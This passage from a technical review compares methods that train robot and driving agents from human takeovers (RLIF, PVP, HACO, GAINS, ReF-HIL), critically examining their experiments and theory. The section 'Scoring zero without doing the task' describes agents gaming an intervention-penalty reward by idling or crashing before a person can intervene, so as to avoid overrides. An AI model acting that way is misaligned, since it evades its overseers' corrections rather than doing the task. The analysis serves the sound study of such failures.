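In the simplest test, the agent has to cross a 6-by-6 grid along a particular route. RLIF, using exact value iteration instead of a neural network, learned the route from the overrides alone. The harder tasks are a robot hand with 24 joints that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The table gives scores normalized so that a reference expert scores 100. The last column shows the best score among four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

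| Task | Level of supervisor's actions | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF has little or no advantage on the pen and walker tasks when the corrections are good. When they are poor, the imitation methods usually fall to near the supervisor's performance, but RLIF mostly doesn't. Across all nine combinations of task and supervisor level, RLIF's score averages about 2.3 times that of the best DAgger variant.

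Some of that advantage comes from the supervisor's judgment. Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with the same level-20 walker expert while changing only the quality of Q_ref. RLIF scored 34 with a reference function learned from a level-10 expert, 67 with one from a level-60 expert, and 103 with one from a level-110 expert. The last score is the one in the main table, so the supervisor in the main experiment was a very poor walker with nearly perfect judgment of walking. The DAgger variants didn't have access to this judgment, because their supervisors intervened at random or when the expert's action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold. HG-DAgger with the same value-based timing would have been a fairer comparison.

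Even the level-10 judge helped, since 34 is above the supervisor's own level of 20. But training can be very unstable. The three RLIF runs with a level-10 judge and a level-110 expert had a mean of 79 and a standard deviation of 50.

The scores with random timing are puzzling because a random override carries no information about the agent's mistakes, yet the hopper still reached 75 with a level-15 supervisor and 104 with a level-40 one. The starting data probably explains this. RLIF's replay buffer began with 50 expert trajectories for the hopper and the pen and 10 for the walker, all with rewards of 0. Random overrides put −1 on some of the agent's steps but never on the demonstrations. Expert steps therefore have a higher average reward than the agent's steps, as in SQIL, but with a lower baseline.

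Most of the penalties also fall outside the steps the supervisor controls, so random timing should favour copying the supervisor too. This fits the walker's scores under random timing, which were 107, 76 and 19 with supervisors at levels 110, 70 and 20. RLIF with value-based timing probably benefits from the demonstrations as well, so its simulated results don't come from the timing of overrides alone.

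The underlying RL algorithm may matter too. With value-based interventions, a baseline using IQL, a different RL algorithm, averaged 43, 38 and 27 on the three tasks, while RLIF averaged 78, 104 and 109.

### Human supervisors

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real seven-jointed robot arm, with a person who took control by touching a 3D mouse. Using camera images, the arm had to either fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres or hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. Training for each task started with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. RLIF reached 100 per cent success on the peg after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes including resets, and 95 per cent on the cloth after seven rounds. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so even the perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83 per cent.

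*Q-OIL* reports a much worse result for RLIF with four people supervising two simulated robot tasks. RLIF learned neither task within the budget, which was 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. The paper also compares RLIF's model of a supervisor with real interventions. When a value-gap rule of this kind predicted an override, it was right 11 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guesses at the same overall rate. A rule based on recent progress was better but still a weak predictor, at 17.5 per cent.

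Episode length may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues' robot episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so a −1 always came fairly soon after its cause. The longer of the simulated tasks in *Q-OIL* takes about 400 steps. If people override in response to several seconds of poor progress, the same action in the same state can also receive −1 after a long stall and 0 after a good approach, and the critic can only average the two.

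### What the theory assumes

The theoretical question is how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one when it never sees the true reward. Luo and colleagues assume true rewards between 0 and 1, a supervisor that follows the value-gap rule with β above 0.5, and expert and reference policies whose own actions would pass that rule. They also replace the −1 and 0 with a reward of 0 for an override and 1 for any other step. The argument then has three steps:

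1. An action that passes the rule earns β on average, and one that fails it earns 1 − β, which is less.
2. Since some action always passes, a policy that maximizes this reward never chooses one that fails.
3. The policy therefore loses at most δ, as judged by the reference values, at each step where it departs from the reference or the expert.

Let V* be the best possible value, V_ref and V_exp the values of the reference and expert policies, and ε the larger of the two rates at which the learned policy departs from them. The shortfall is then at most

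min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

Luo and colleagues bound DAgger's shortfall by V* − V_exp + δε / (1 − γ). Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference 95 and the expert 60, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 5 + 2 = 7, and DAgger's is at most 40 + 2 = 42. The difference comes entirely from the quality of the supervisor's judgment, which is consistent with the result of the walker experiment.

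The RLIF paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but its proof doesn't establish that. The proof compares two upper bounds, and a method with a higher bound may still do better. The DAgger bound also describes a policy that maximizes RLIF's reward when the reference and the expert are the same, not one trained by imitation. A two-action example meant to show that the bounds are tight contains a sign error. The learned policy should choose the better action with a probability δ lower than the reference does, not δ higher. The example works with that correction.

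The theory also places the reward differently from the algorithm. In the proof, the reward at s2 depends on the action proposed at s2, while the algorithm assigns the −1 to a1. Moving every penalty one step earlier hardly changes the total over a long drive, but it changes which action the critic learns to value less. The old −1 also stays in the buffer after the agent has learned to handle s2 well.

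A separate result gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed to maximize the intervention reward. The bound has the same order as the one for learning from the true reward, but the result assumes a finite set of states and applies to an algorithm other than RLPD.

### Scoring zero without doing the task

RLIF only gives penalties, so the highest possible return is zero, and every policy that the person never overrides gets it. Keeping the car still in a safe place could be one such policy. HACO, by contrast, has a proxy value that rewards human-like driving, which gives the agent an incentive to move.

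Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor would let some agents wait forever. In practice, they used a relative version of their rule, in which the supervisor objects when the agent's action is worth less than, for example, 97 per cent of the expert's. If waiting leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing, waiting one step and then acting well is worth γ times as much as acting well now, or 99 per cent, so one more step of waiting always passes. The agent can stand still for the whole episode without a penalty, apart from the occasional random override that any policy would receive.

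The theorem doesn't exclude this. If completing the task is worth 1, δ is 0.03 and the agent departs from the reference everywhere, the last term of the bound is 3, which is more than the 1 the agent could lose by failing the task. The published experiments show no such agent, perhaps because a walker or a hopper has to keep moving to make use of its balance, and because the robot operator was watching for any poor performance.

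Real people are less vulnerable to this loophole than the simulated supervisor because they respond to stalled progress. If a person waits five seconds before taking over from a stationary car, the last idle step gets a reward of −1 and, at ten steps a second, TD learning gives the first idle step a value of about −0.61. This habit makes people a poor match for RLIF's model, but it closes the loophole as long as they treat idleness as a fault, which a supervisor told to intervene only in danger would not do.

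HACO's stationary agent is an ambiguous warning about penalising overrides. Li and colleagues attribute its behaviour to mistimed penalties, which kept it from identifying how to drive correctly. It may have learned that moving led to takeovers however it drove. Even full HACO produces cars that drive slowly and often yield at intersections, because the person usually slowed the car down when taking over.

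An agent can also avoid overrides by failing faster than the person can react. If the car crashes and the episode ends before anyone takes over, RLIF gives no penalty, so a two-second drive that ends this way gets a return of 0, while a 50-second drive with one override gets less than 0. If the reward were instead 1 for each step without an override, as in the theory, the crash would get about 18 and the long drive more than 98. The two versions are equivalent only if episodes never end or all last equally long. Iavorskaia and colleagues add a separate penalty for failed episodes, but a person or a detector has to recognize the failure.

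## Late overrides and imperfect human actions

Most of the calculations so far assume that the person takes over at the right moment and drives well. Real supervisors make three kinds of error. They take over late, so the training signal lands on the wrong step. They miss a mistake, so the log records a bad action as acceptable. Or they correct badly, so a poor action gets a high value.

### Three errors in the driving log

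Suppose a0 is the real mistake in the driving log. The agent turns towards the edge at s0, where an alert person would have overridden it. The table shows the values that PVP's fixed labels and RLIF's override penalty produce under each kind of error, assuming no further overrides.

| Human error | PVP | RLIF |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at s2 instead of s0 | a0 can rise to about +0.98 | a1 gets −1 and a0 about −0.99 |
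| Never takes over | a0 drifts towards 0 if no labelled state follows | a0 gets 0 |
| Corrects badly, then repairs the error while still driving | The poor correction gets about 0.995 | The poor correction gets 0 |

RLIF handles the late takeover better because TD learning carries the penalty back to a0. The penalty also lowers the values of the steps before a0, which were fine, but further training can correct those values. Once the agent has learned a safe action at s0, arriving at s0 no longer predicts an override, while a0 keeps its low value.

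The penalty does more harm if the agent has already begun to recover. Suppose it swerves at s0 and steers back at s1, but the person, still reacting to the swerve, grabs the wheel at s2. RLIF then gives −1 to the recovery and only −0.99 to the swerve. Under PVP the two labels may largely cancel, and HACO's cosine cost would be close to zero.

Missed takeovers matter less under PVP than under RLIF. Under PVP, an unlabelled action near 0 still ranks below a human action at +1, if the person has demonstrated one in a similar state. Under RLIF, 0 is the highest possible value, but occasional misses still do little damage. If the person overrides after a bad action 70 per cent of the time and after a good one 5 per cent of the time, the values average −0.70 and −0.05, so the good action still ranks higher. A mistake that the camera angle always hides does more damage, because the bad action then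 averages 0 and ranks above the good one.

Poor corrections are a bigger problem for PVP than for RLIF, because RLIF never rewards the agent for copying them. PVP's TD loss lowers the value of a human action only if something bad or unlabelled follows, so it doesn't lower the value of a mistake if the person keeps driving and fixes it.

### PVP's bound on violations during training

Peng and colleagues address human error in a theorem. They define an indicator C(s, a) that equals 1 when an action violates the person's intention and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm never sees C. The theorem limits the discounted number of violations among the actions that the car executes during training:

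E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

The terms are:

- κ, the largest probability that, at a given step, the agent proposes a violating action and the person lets it through,
- ε, the largest probability that the person's own action is a violation,
- ψ, the intervention rate, meaning the share of steps the person controls,
- γ, the discount factor.

The proof is short. Each executed action comes either from the agent, unhindered, or from the person. At each step, the probability of a violation by the agent is at most κ, and the probability of a violation by the person is at most εψ. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ).

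The intervention rate in the MetaDrive keyboard experiment was 0.37. Nobody measured κ or ε, so this example assumes κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the discounted sum of violations is (0.01 + 0.37 × 0.02)/(1 − 0.99) = 1.74. If every action were a violation, the sum would be 100.

κ is smaller than the share of mistakes the person misses. If the agent errs on a tenth of all steps and the person misses a tenth of those errors, κ is 0.01. Late takeovers count towards κ too, since every step of delay is a step on which a bad action got through. Over 40,000 steps, a κ of 0.01 leaves room for 400 such steps. At ten steps a second, 80 takeovers that each came half a second late would use them all up.

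The term εψ is valid if ε is the person's error rate during takeovers. But the assumption as written averages errors over all states, and people probably make more mistakes during takeovers because takeovers tend to start in difficult situations. If we know only that the error rate averages 0.02 over all states, the safe bound is (κ + ε)/(1 − γ), or 3.0 in this example.

The bound covers the agent and the person driving together, so it no longer applies once the supervisor is removed. It does not depend on the value function or the loss, and therefore holds equally for an agent that never learns anything. An agent that errs on a tenth of all steps has a discounted violation count of about 10 when it drives alone, even if the count stayed below 1.74 when the same agent trained under supervision.

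This appendix does not show how suboptimal human behaviour damages learning, although Peng and colleagues write in their list of limitations that it will. It contains the two assumptions on human error, the theorem and its proof, but no experiment. No other part of the paper varies the quality of the human's driving either. The closest it comes is a comparison of gamepad, keyboard and steering wheel, which changes the form of the input. It is plausible that suboptimal behaviour damages learning, but the evidence has to come from other work.

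The suggested remedy is to add a sparse cost to the environment and use constrained optimization to penalize bad demonstrations. That would bring back some of the hand-written feedback that PVP was meant to avoid.

### How late and how poor people are

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of a robot policy failing at 52 manipulation tasks, five times each, and marked when they would step in. For both operators, over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39 per cent of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100, or over 3.3 seconds.

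The same people watched the same footage, so differences between situations can't explain the spread. However, the study had only two operators, and watching a recording isn't the same as holding the controls. Someone on a fifth viewing also knows what is coming. The study also measures inconsistency rather than lateness, so an operator who always reacted two seconds after the mistake would look perfectly consistent.

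In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size that differed in how late the expert stepped in. The average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. The expert was a trained policy that acted well throughout, so delay does harm even when the corrections are good.

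The same researchers had people supervise simulated cars, and the supervisors sometimes overrode late without being told to. Sometimes they didn't react in time. At other times they saw the car making a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Waiting is reasonable when the agent is improving, so this second kind of delay may become more common as training goes on.

*Q-OIL* has the best data on poor corrections, from the eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm. The paper estimates how long the robot would take to reach its goal after a given action, relative to the best available one. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations people gave when they weren't correcting the robot. A single command can rarely triple the time to the goal, so errors in the learned reference values probably inflate both figures. The comparison between them is more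 informative and suggests that people act less well when they have to take over.

The results for whole takeovers are similar. By the same reference values, 83.0 per cent made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30.1 per cent left the robot further from its goal than when the person stepped in.

Some corrections are good actions that follow a different plan from the robot's. The robot may have learned to grasp an object from the left while the person grasps it from the right. Both work, but PVP assigns a value of +1 to the person's first move and −1 to the robot's, so the robot's good plan counts as a mistake.

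### GAINS

Zhang and colleagues published GAINS in August 2026 to address inconsistent override timing. Like RLIF, it gives a reward of −1 to the step before an override, but it also adds a reward of +10 for completing the task, which RLIF does not. Safety violations also receive −1, and on real robots all remaining steps receive −0.05.

GAINS learns a distribution of returns for each action, rather than only the average that an ordinary critic learns, because the same action in similar states may lead to an override on one occasion and to success on another. With GAINS's discount factor of 0.97, a guaranteed success 26 steps away is worth about 4.5. An action that leads half the time to immediate success and half the time to an override with no further reward is also worth 4.5 on average, so an ordinary critic would give both about the same value.

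Each of GAINS's two critics describes the distribution of returns by 25 quantiles, which are values that a given share of returns falls below. Training fits them with an asymmetric loss. For the 10 per cent quantile, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles near the bottom of the distribution.

Three further parts build on this:

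- **Truncation.** When GAINS computes a TD target, it pools the 50 quantiles of both critics and discards the highest two. This counters inflated values, which Zhang and colleagues blame for robots that keep returning to bad states after repeated corrections.
- **A rescaled loss.** The standard loss is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so an error of 10 pushes the critic no harder than an error of 1. GAINS moves the threshold to 10, the size of the success reward.
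- **Cautious action choice.** During training, the robot samples several actions from its policy, averages the lower quantiles of each and executes the action with the best average. The cut-off is the lowest 50 or 70 per cent, depending on the task.

In the example, the average over the lower half is about 4.5 for the certain success and −1 for the gamble, so the robot picks the certain success.

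The cautious choice helps most with missed takeovers. Suppose a person catches a certain mistake only 30 per cent of the time, and the return is −1 when they catch it and 0 when they do not. The average return is −0.3, but the average over the lower half of returns is −0.6. Unfortunately, a good action that draws false alarms 30 per cent of the time also gets −0.6.

GAINS helps less with late takeovers because it doesn't estimate the delay or move the −1 penalty to an earlier step. If an operator is always half a second late, the returns are consistent and the distribution is narrow, but the penalty is still at the wrong step.

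In the simulated experiments, human operators chose when to intervene, while trained expert policies supplied the corrections. This separates the effects of bad timing from those of bad corrections. On a task of pushing three boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that this was 44 per cent (presumably percentage points) above RLIF and 67 per cent above HIL-SERL, a method that stores human corrections in the replay buffer but doesn't penalize overrides. GAINS also clearly did best at straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates the better actions in its data did about as well as GAINS and learned faster, probably because the expert's corrections were so reliable.

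GAINS had a clear lead only on the box and rope tasks, and the experts for those tasks were trained with GAINS because the standard algorithm learned them too slowly. Every method received the same corrections, but a GAINS learner may benefit more from corrections by a policy that solves the task the way GAINS does.

The tests on real robots avoid the problem, since people supplied both the timing and the actions. Within 35 to 60 minutes, GAINS exceeded 90 per cent success at both picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. RLIF did poorly with the plug, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the robot blocked the operator's view and delayed the interventions.

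The ablations on the box task removed one component at a time. Without the cautious choice, success fell by 13.4 per cent and the robot committed 28 more safety violations during training. Replacing the distribution with an ordinary average also clearly lowered success. The largest reported drop, 30.7 per cent, came from restoring the standard loss threshold. The robot then violated safety limits less often but failed to finish the task.

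That last result has little to do with human timing. An override penalty of 1 already fits within the standard threshold, so raising the threshold mainly strengthens the signal from the success reward. In a reward-free version, where most returns would lie between −1 and 0, this component would have almost no effect. The experiments also do not vary how inconsistent the operators are. A comparison with perfectly timed overrides would show whether GAINS's advantage comes from handling bad timing or from being a better RL algorithm in general.

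Zhang and colleagues gave their RLIF baseline the success reward and safety penalties too, and compared it with the original, reward-free version on a cabinet-opening task. The two did equally well for about 3,000 steps. The original then got rapidly worse, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was learning mainly to avoid interventions. This is only one task, but we would expect this failure from a reward that a robot can maximize by doing nothing.

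### ReF-HIL

To attribute an override to an earlier step, a method must guess how late the person intervened. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) marks up to ten of the agent's steps before each override, which is one second on the robot used. Most of those steps may not have been mistakes, so the method keeps the effect of a wrong guess small.

The method first trains a separate learner on successful human experience, consisting of 20 demonstrations per task and any takeovers the person carried through to success. This learner produces a reference action for each state and an estimate of that action's value. The main critic then expresses the value of every other action as a difference from the reference action's value.

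For each marked step, with executed action a_pre and reference action a_ref, the ranking loss is

max(0, c + Q(s, a_pre) − Q(s, a_ref)),

where c is the small cost the task charges for every step. (The actual critic predicts values over several time horizons, and the loss uses the average difference.) Suppose c is 0.01, the reference action is worth 0.60 and the marked action 0.65. The loss is 0.06, and training lowers the marked action until it reaches 0.59. Then the push stops. If the marked action is identical to the reference action, the difference between them is always zero and the step has no effect on the critic.

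A step that was fine therefore loses little, ending up just below the reference action, whereas RLIF would give the last step before the takeover a full −1. This may be why ReF-HIL can mark ten steps without much harm. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they tried EIL's approach with a 30-step window, because it marked every step in the window as bad and many of them were fine.

The second part is a floor under the reference action's value. In states from successful human experience, a loss raises the critic's estimate only when it is below the separate learner's estimate. Unlike PVP's fixed +1, this floor depends on what happened after the action, so a clumsy correction that took a long time to succeed sets a lower floor than one that succeeded quickly.

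People can also mark a state as unrecoverable. Both learners then fit the state's value to the cost of continuing without ever succeeding. This covers some cases where the person failed to take over, as long as they notice the result.

Finally, ReF-HIL limits how far actions may stray from human ones. A network learns a score that is high near the actions people took in similar states, and an action is allowed if its score is at least 90 per cent of the reference action's. If people always took the same action in a state and the score followed a bell curve around it, the allowed region would extend about 0.46 standard deviations to either side. Outside the region, the critic's estimate is the reference value minus both c and the squared distance to the reference action, which pushes the policy back into the region. Inside it, the policy can pick the action with the highest value, with no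 penalty for departing from the human's choice.

Poor corrections can still get in here, because the score trains on every human-controlled step, including brief corrections in episodes that failed.

The researchers compared ReF-HIL with three methods on a real robot arm, including SiLRI, which imitates people less closely where their interventions are less certain. The table gives success rates without human help.

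| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Assembling a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Routing a two-branch cable | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90 per cent after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. The gaps are far too large to come from chance in the 60 test attempts behind each figure. But those attempts all used the final policy from training, and the reported spreads don't cover variation between training runs. The comparison also leaves out PVP and RLIF, the two methods whose use of overrides ReF-HIL most directly revises.

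Removing the floor and the ranking loss together lowered success on all five tasks, most on cable routing, where it fell from 95.0 to 46.7 per cent. No version removed only one of them, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from assigning blame to the steps before an override and how much from using the value of successful human behaviour.

The limit on actions added 18.3 percentage points on cable routing, but removing it raised gear assembly from 95 to 100 per cent and cut the number of steps by about half. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit can hurt performance when a task needs only small adjustments and the human corrections are inconsistent.

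In another test on cable routing, they kept the limit but added a penalty for departing from the reference action inside the allowed region. After about 70 minutes, this version succeeded 45 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the original. The reference policy alone reached 65 per cent in a separate run. With only one run per version, the exact gap means little, but the result fits the idea that constant imitation keeps an agent near its supervisor's level.

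### Repairs without a task reward

GAINS and ReF-HIL both learn from a task reward, so neither shows that its repair would work without one. In GAINS, the success reward gives the robot an incentive to act at all. ReF-HIL's floor depends on the reward to distinguish good human actions from poor ones, because without rewards the separate learner would have no outcomes to learn from. The ranking loss looks easier to transfer to reward-free methods, since it needs only the timing of the override and a reference action. One could add it to PVP, though neither paper tries this.

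Zhu and colleagues correct for late takeovers without a task reward, but they use imitation learning instead of a value function. In their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the person rates each takeover from 1, for stepping in after a minor slip, to 4, for stepping in too late to prevent a crash. They can give these ratings after driving, when they usually know how late they were.

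LfDI uses the ratings to compare 30-step stretches of driving. When someone takes over at error level 3, the stretch before the takeover should contain more error than one in which they were watching for level 3 or lower and never stepped in. A network learns a cost for each action from many such pairs, without anyone labeling which of the 30 steps was at fault. A second loss trains the network to predict the size of random noise added to the expert's actions. The policy then learns to imitate the expert while keeping its cost low in every state.

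In a highway simulation with human supervisors, 34 per cent of LfDI's test drives ended early in a crash or similar failure, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Some of that difference came from extra unsupervised drives, which LfDI can use because a crash automatically counts as a 4. Without those drives, LfDI's failure rate was 50 per cent. With much rougher ratings, it was 58 per cent, so the method depends on people judging their own lateness fairly well. The gains were smaller elsewhere. At an intersection, LfDI had fewer failures than HG-DAgger but completed the turn about equally often.

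The learned cost applies to one action at a time, and LfDI has no TD loss to propagate it to earlier steps. LfDI can assign cost to an early mistake only if the mistake falls within the 30-step window.

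## From learned values to behaviour, and the measured results

A value function only scores actions, so an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions from those scores. PVP uses DQN's rule for discrete actions and TD3's for continuous ones, but leaves out the random actions agents normally take to explore.

### From scores to actions

In MiniGrid, the agent takes the action with the highest value:

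μ_n(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a).

If turning left scores −0.2, going forward 0.7 and turning right 0.1, the agent goes forward. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change this, because only the differences between scores in the same state affect the choice.

In the driving tasks, TD3 trains an actor μ(s; φ), where φ stands for the network's weights, to maximize

J(φ) = E[Q(s, μ(s; φ))].

Each update follows the slope of the critic at the actor's own current action.

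Suppose that at s2 in the driving log, the critic's estimate for steering angle x is 1 − 1.39(x + 0.6)². This peaks at +1 for the human's −0.6 and falls to −1 for the agent's 0.6. If we update the steering angle directly by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, it moves from 0.6 to about −0.36 after five updates and −0.55 after ten. It then settles at −0.6, so the actor copies the human even though its objective has no imitation term.

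This works only because the curve peaks at the human's action. PVP's label loss sets the critic's value at that action but not its slope, so it doesn't guarantee a peak there. With the straight-line critic considered earlier, the same actor would keep steering further left until it reached full lock.

### Why PVP removes random actions

In the MiniGrid experiments, the ordinary DQN agent ends training with a 5 per cent chance of taking a random action. PVP keeps this chance at zero throughout training. Peng and colleagues removed the random actions because participants found noisy agents tiring to monitor and correct.

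Removing the noise should also make overrides easier to interpret, since the rejected action is then the policy's actual choice rather than a random departure from it. But the agent also explores less by itself. It meets new situations only as its weights change or when the person takes it somewhere new.

Peng and colleagues tested the choice in CARLA, for both PVP and HACO:

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success rate |
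|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, deterministic | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| PVP, stochastic | 12,300 | 40% | 20% |
| HACO, stochastic as designed | 4,800 | 52% | 40% |
| HACO, deterministic | 5,100 | 49% | 20% |

The participants reported that the stochastic PVP agents oscillated and sometimes swerved towards the side of the road too suddenly for them to respond. The person also had to drive for nearly twice as many steps, and the result was much worse.

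However, the test changed more than the noise, because the stochastic version replaces TD3 with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which normally gives the policy a bonus for randomness. If Peng and colleagues kept that bonus, some of the critic's values no longer came from human labels. Adding noise to TD3's actions would have been a cleaner test. HACO didn't benefit from a deterministic policy, so removing randomness isn't enough to make an override method work. HACO's apparent drop from 40 to 20 per cent may be chance, since it is a difference of only three drives if each version had 15.

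### The main experiments

Peng and colleagues recruited five college students aged 20 to 30, all with a driving licence and experience of video games. They practised with every device and environment until they had at least ten successful episodes. The researchers randomized the order of devices, tasks and algorithms so that the participants' growing skill wouldn't favour one method. After training, the agent drove without supervision.

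| Driving experiment | Human steps / all steps | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, keyboard | 14,600 / 40,000 | 85.7% success |
| MetaDrive, gamepad | 7,400 / 40,000 | 92.0% success |
| MetaDrive, wheel | 10,300 / 40,000 | 80.8% success |
| CARLA, wheel | 6,600 / 24,000 | 73% success, 92% of the route completed |
| GTA V, keyboard | 1,200 / 20,000 | Similar to ordinary TD3 after 300,000 steps |

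The GTA V run took 16 minutes. PVP also solved MiniGrid's Two Room task, in which the agent must find and open a door to reach the goal. Ordinary DQN failed that task and learned more slowly than PVP on two other MiniGrid tasks, one easier and one harder.

These experiments differ in how well they test generalization. MetaDrive used 50 new scenes for testing. GTA V used two scenes for training and one new scene for testing. CARLA and MiniGrid had no separate test environments.

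In MetaDrive, PVP learned from far less driving than agents that received the environment reward. After a million steps, TD3 succeeded in 70 per cent of test drives and SAC in 82 per cent. They crashed about 1,700 and 2,800 times during training, compared with about 77 times in PVP's 40,000 steps. Much of the difference in crashes comes from having a person ready to take over.

However, the finished PVP agent was less safe than SAC, TD3 and the human drivers as measured by collision cost, which adds 1 for every time step in which the car hits something. With the keyboard, PVP averaged 0.90 per test drive, compared with 0.73 for SAC, 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for the human drivers. Its average was higher still with the gamepad (1.31) and the wheel (1.54). In the keyboard experiment, PVP was safer only than the other human-in-the-loop methods and some weaker baselines, although Peng and colleagues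 state on the project page that it greatly improves safety at test time. The success rate doesn't reflect collisions because it measures only whether the car reaches its destination.

Adding an environment reward lowered the success rate in both simulators, but the MetaDrive agent crashed only 30 times during training, and its collision cost in testing was 0.77. MetaDrive's reward includes a collision term, which may have made the agent more cautious. Peng and colleagues appear to have trained each of these versions only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

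### Comparison with other override methods

Peng and colleagues also compared PVP with three methods that learn from overrides:

| Method | MetaDrive keyboard, human / all steps | MetaDrive success | CARLA human steps | CARLA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 / 40,000 | 85.7% | 6,600 | 73% |
| IWR | 35,800 / 45,000 | 46.5% | 5,700 | 60% |
| HACO | 19,200 / 40,000 | 13.9% | 4,800 | 40% |
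| HG-DAgger | 39,000 / 51,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 | 47% |

The human steps counted for the two imitation methods in MetaDrive probably include 30,000 steps of recorded demonstrations. Li and colleagues had found that both methods needed that many to learn basic driving. Without counting these, IWR would have used only about 5,800 steps of human control, fewer than PVP. Recording the demonstrations took human time too, but a user who already had such a data set might not save any by using PVP.

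Only PVP has a standard deviation in these comparisons, so the other override methods probably had one run each. PVP leads IWR in CARLA by only 13 percentage points, which is a difference of two drives if IWR had 15.

The reported figures come from the best checkpoint, the saved version of the agent that scored highest in testing. If an agent's true success rate were 75 per cent throughout training, and the researchers tested ten checkpoints on 50 drives each, the best score would average about 84 per cent. Choosing the best checkpoint raises the reported score most when performance fluctuates or there are more checkpoints. This can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between PVP and IWR in MetaDrive, but it makes the exact success rates unreliable.

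The participants also rated each method from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, including for stress, where 5 means relaxed.

| Method | Compliance with the person's intentions | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

PVP was clearly less stressful to supervise than HACO but did not differ meaningfully from IWR, whose stress score had a standard deviation of 0.5. The questionnaire's examples of bad behaviour include oscillating, forgetting and failing to learn to accelerate. These closely match the faults in HACO that Peng and colleagues designed PVP to fix, so the wording may have drawn attention to PVP's strengths. Peng and colleagues also don't mention hiding the method's name from participants.

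### Why HACO did so much worse

Li and colleagues reported an 83 per cent success rate for HACO in MetaDrive with a steering wheel. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO for comparison with PVP, it reached 35.5 per cent with a wheel, 13.9 per cent with a keyboard and 0 per cent with a gamepad.

They attribute the differences between devices to extreme inputs, which are most common with a gamepad, because HACO doesn't bound the values it learns for them. The order of the three results fits this explanation, as does a test on a straight road in CARLA, where HACO's steering drifted further from zero as training went on while PVP's stayed steady. But extreme inputs can't account for the gap between 83 and 35.5 per cent, since both runs used a wheel.

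The two papers differ in several other ways:

| | Original HACO experiment | Rerun with a wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps / all steps | 8,300 / 30,000 | 21,200 / 40,000 |
| Training runs | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| CQL temperature, a setting of the ranking loss | 10 | 1 |
| Main software library | RLlib | Stable-Baselines3 |

The smaller batches and higher learning rate would make each update noisier, which could matter a great deal for a loss that never stops pushing values apart. The supervisors may also have intervened differently, since the person controlled 53 per cent of the steps in the rerun, compared with 28 per cent originally. HACO seems sensitive to how people intervene, because it did much worse in Li and colleagues' own test with rarer, longer takeovers. But the causal direction is unclear, because a person also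 has to drive more when the agent drives badly.

The simulator settings also differed. Li and colleagues describe a reward of 20 for reaching the destination, while Peng and colleagues describe one of 10. HACO doesn't train on this reward, but other details of the environment may have changed too. Unfamiliarity with HACO is an unlikely explanation, because all three of its inventors also worked on PVP.

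No published run separates these causes. The original HACO had no bound on its values either, so the missing bound alone can't make it fail. PVP's advantage also disappears when each method's best wheel result is compared. HACO reached 83 per cent with 8,300 human steps, and PVP reached 80.8 per cent with 10,300. The evidence that PVP works across devices and settings is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better driver than a well-tuned HACO.

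Later comparisons don't settle the matter. The ICoPro and OHP-RL experiments described earlier both modified PVP, and neither repeated its original driving experiment.

### PVP on real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou took PVP out of the simulator with a version called PVP4Real. The critic keeps PVP's two losses, while the actor, with its added imitation term, minimizes

−E[Q(s, a)] − E[I(s) log π(a_h | s)],

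where a comes from the current policy. With the added term, the actor no longer depends on the critic having a peak at the human action.

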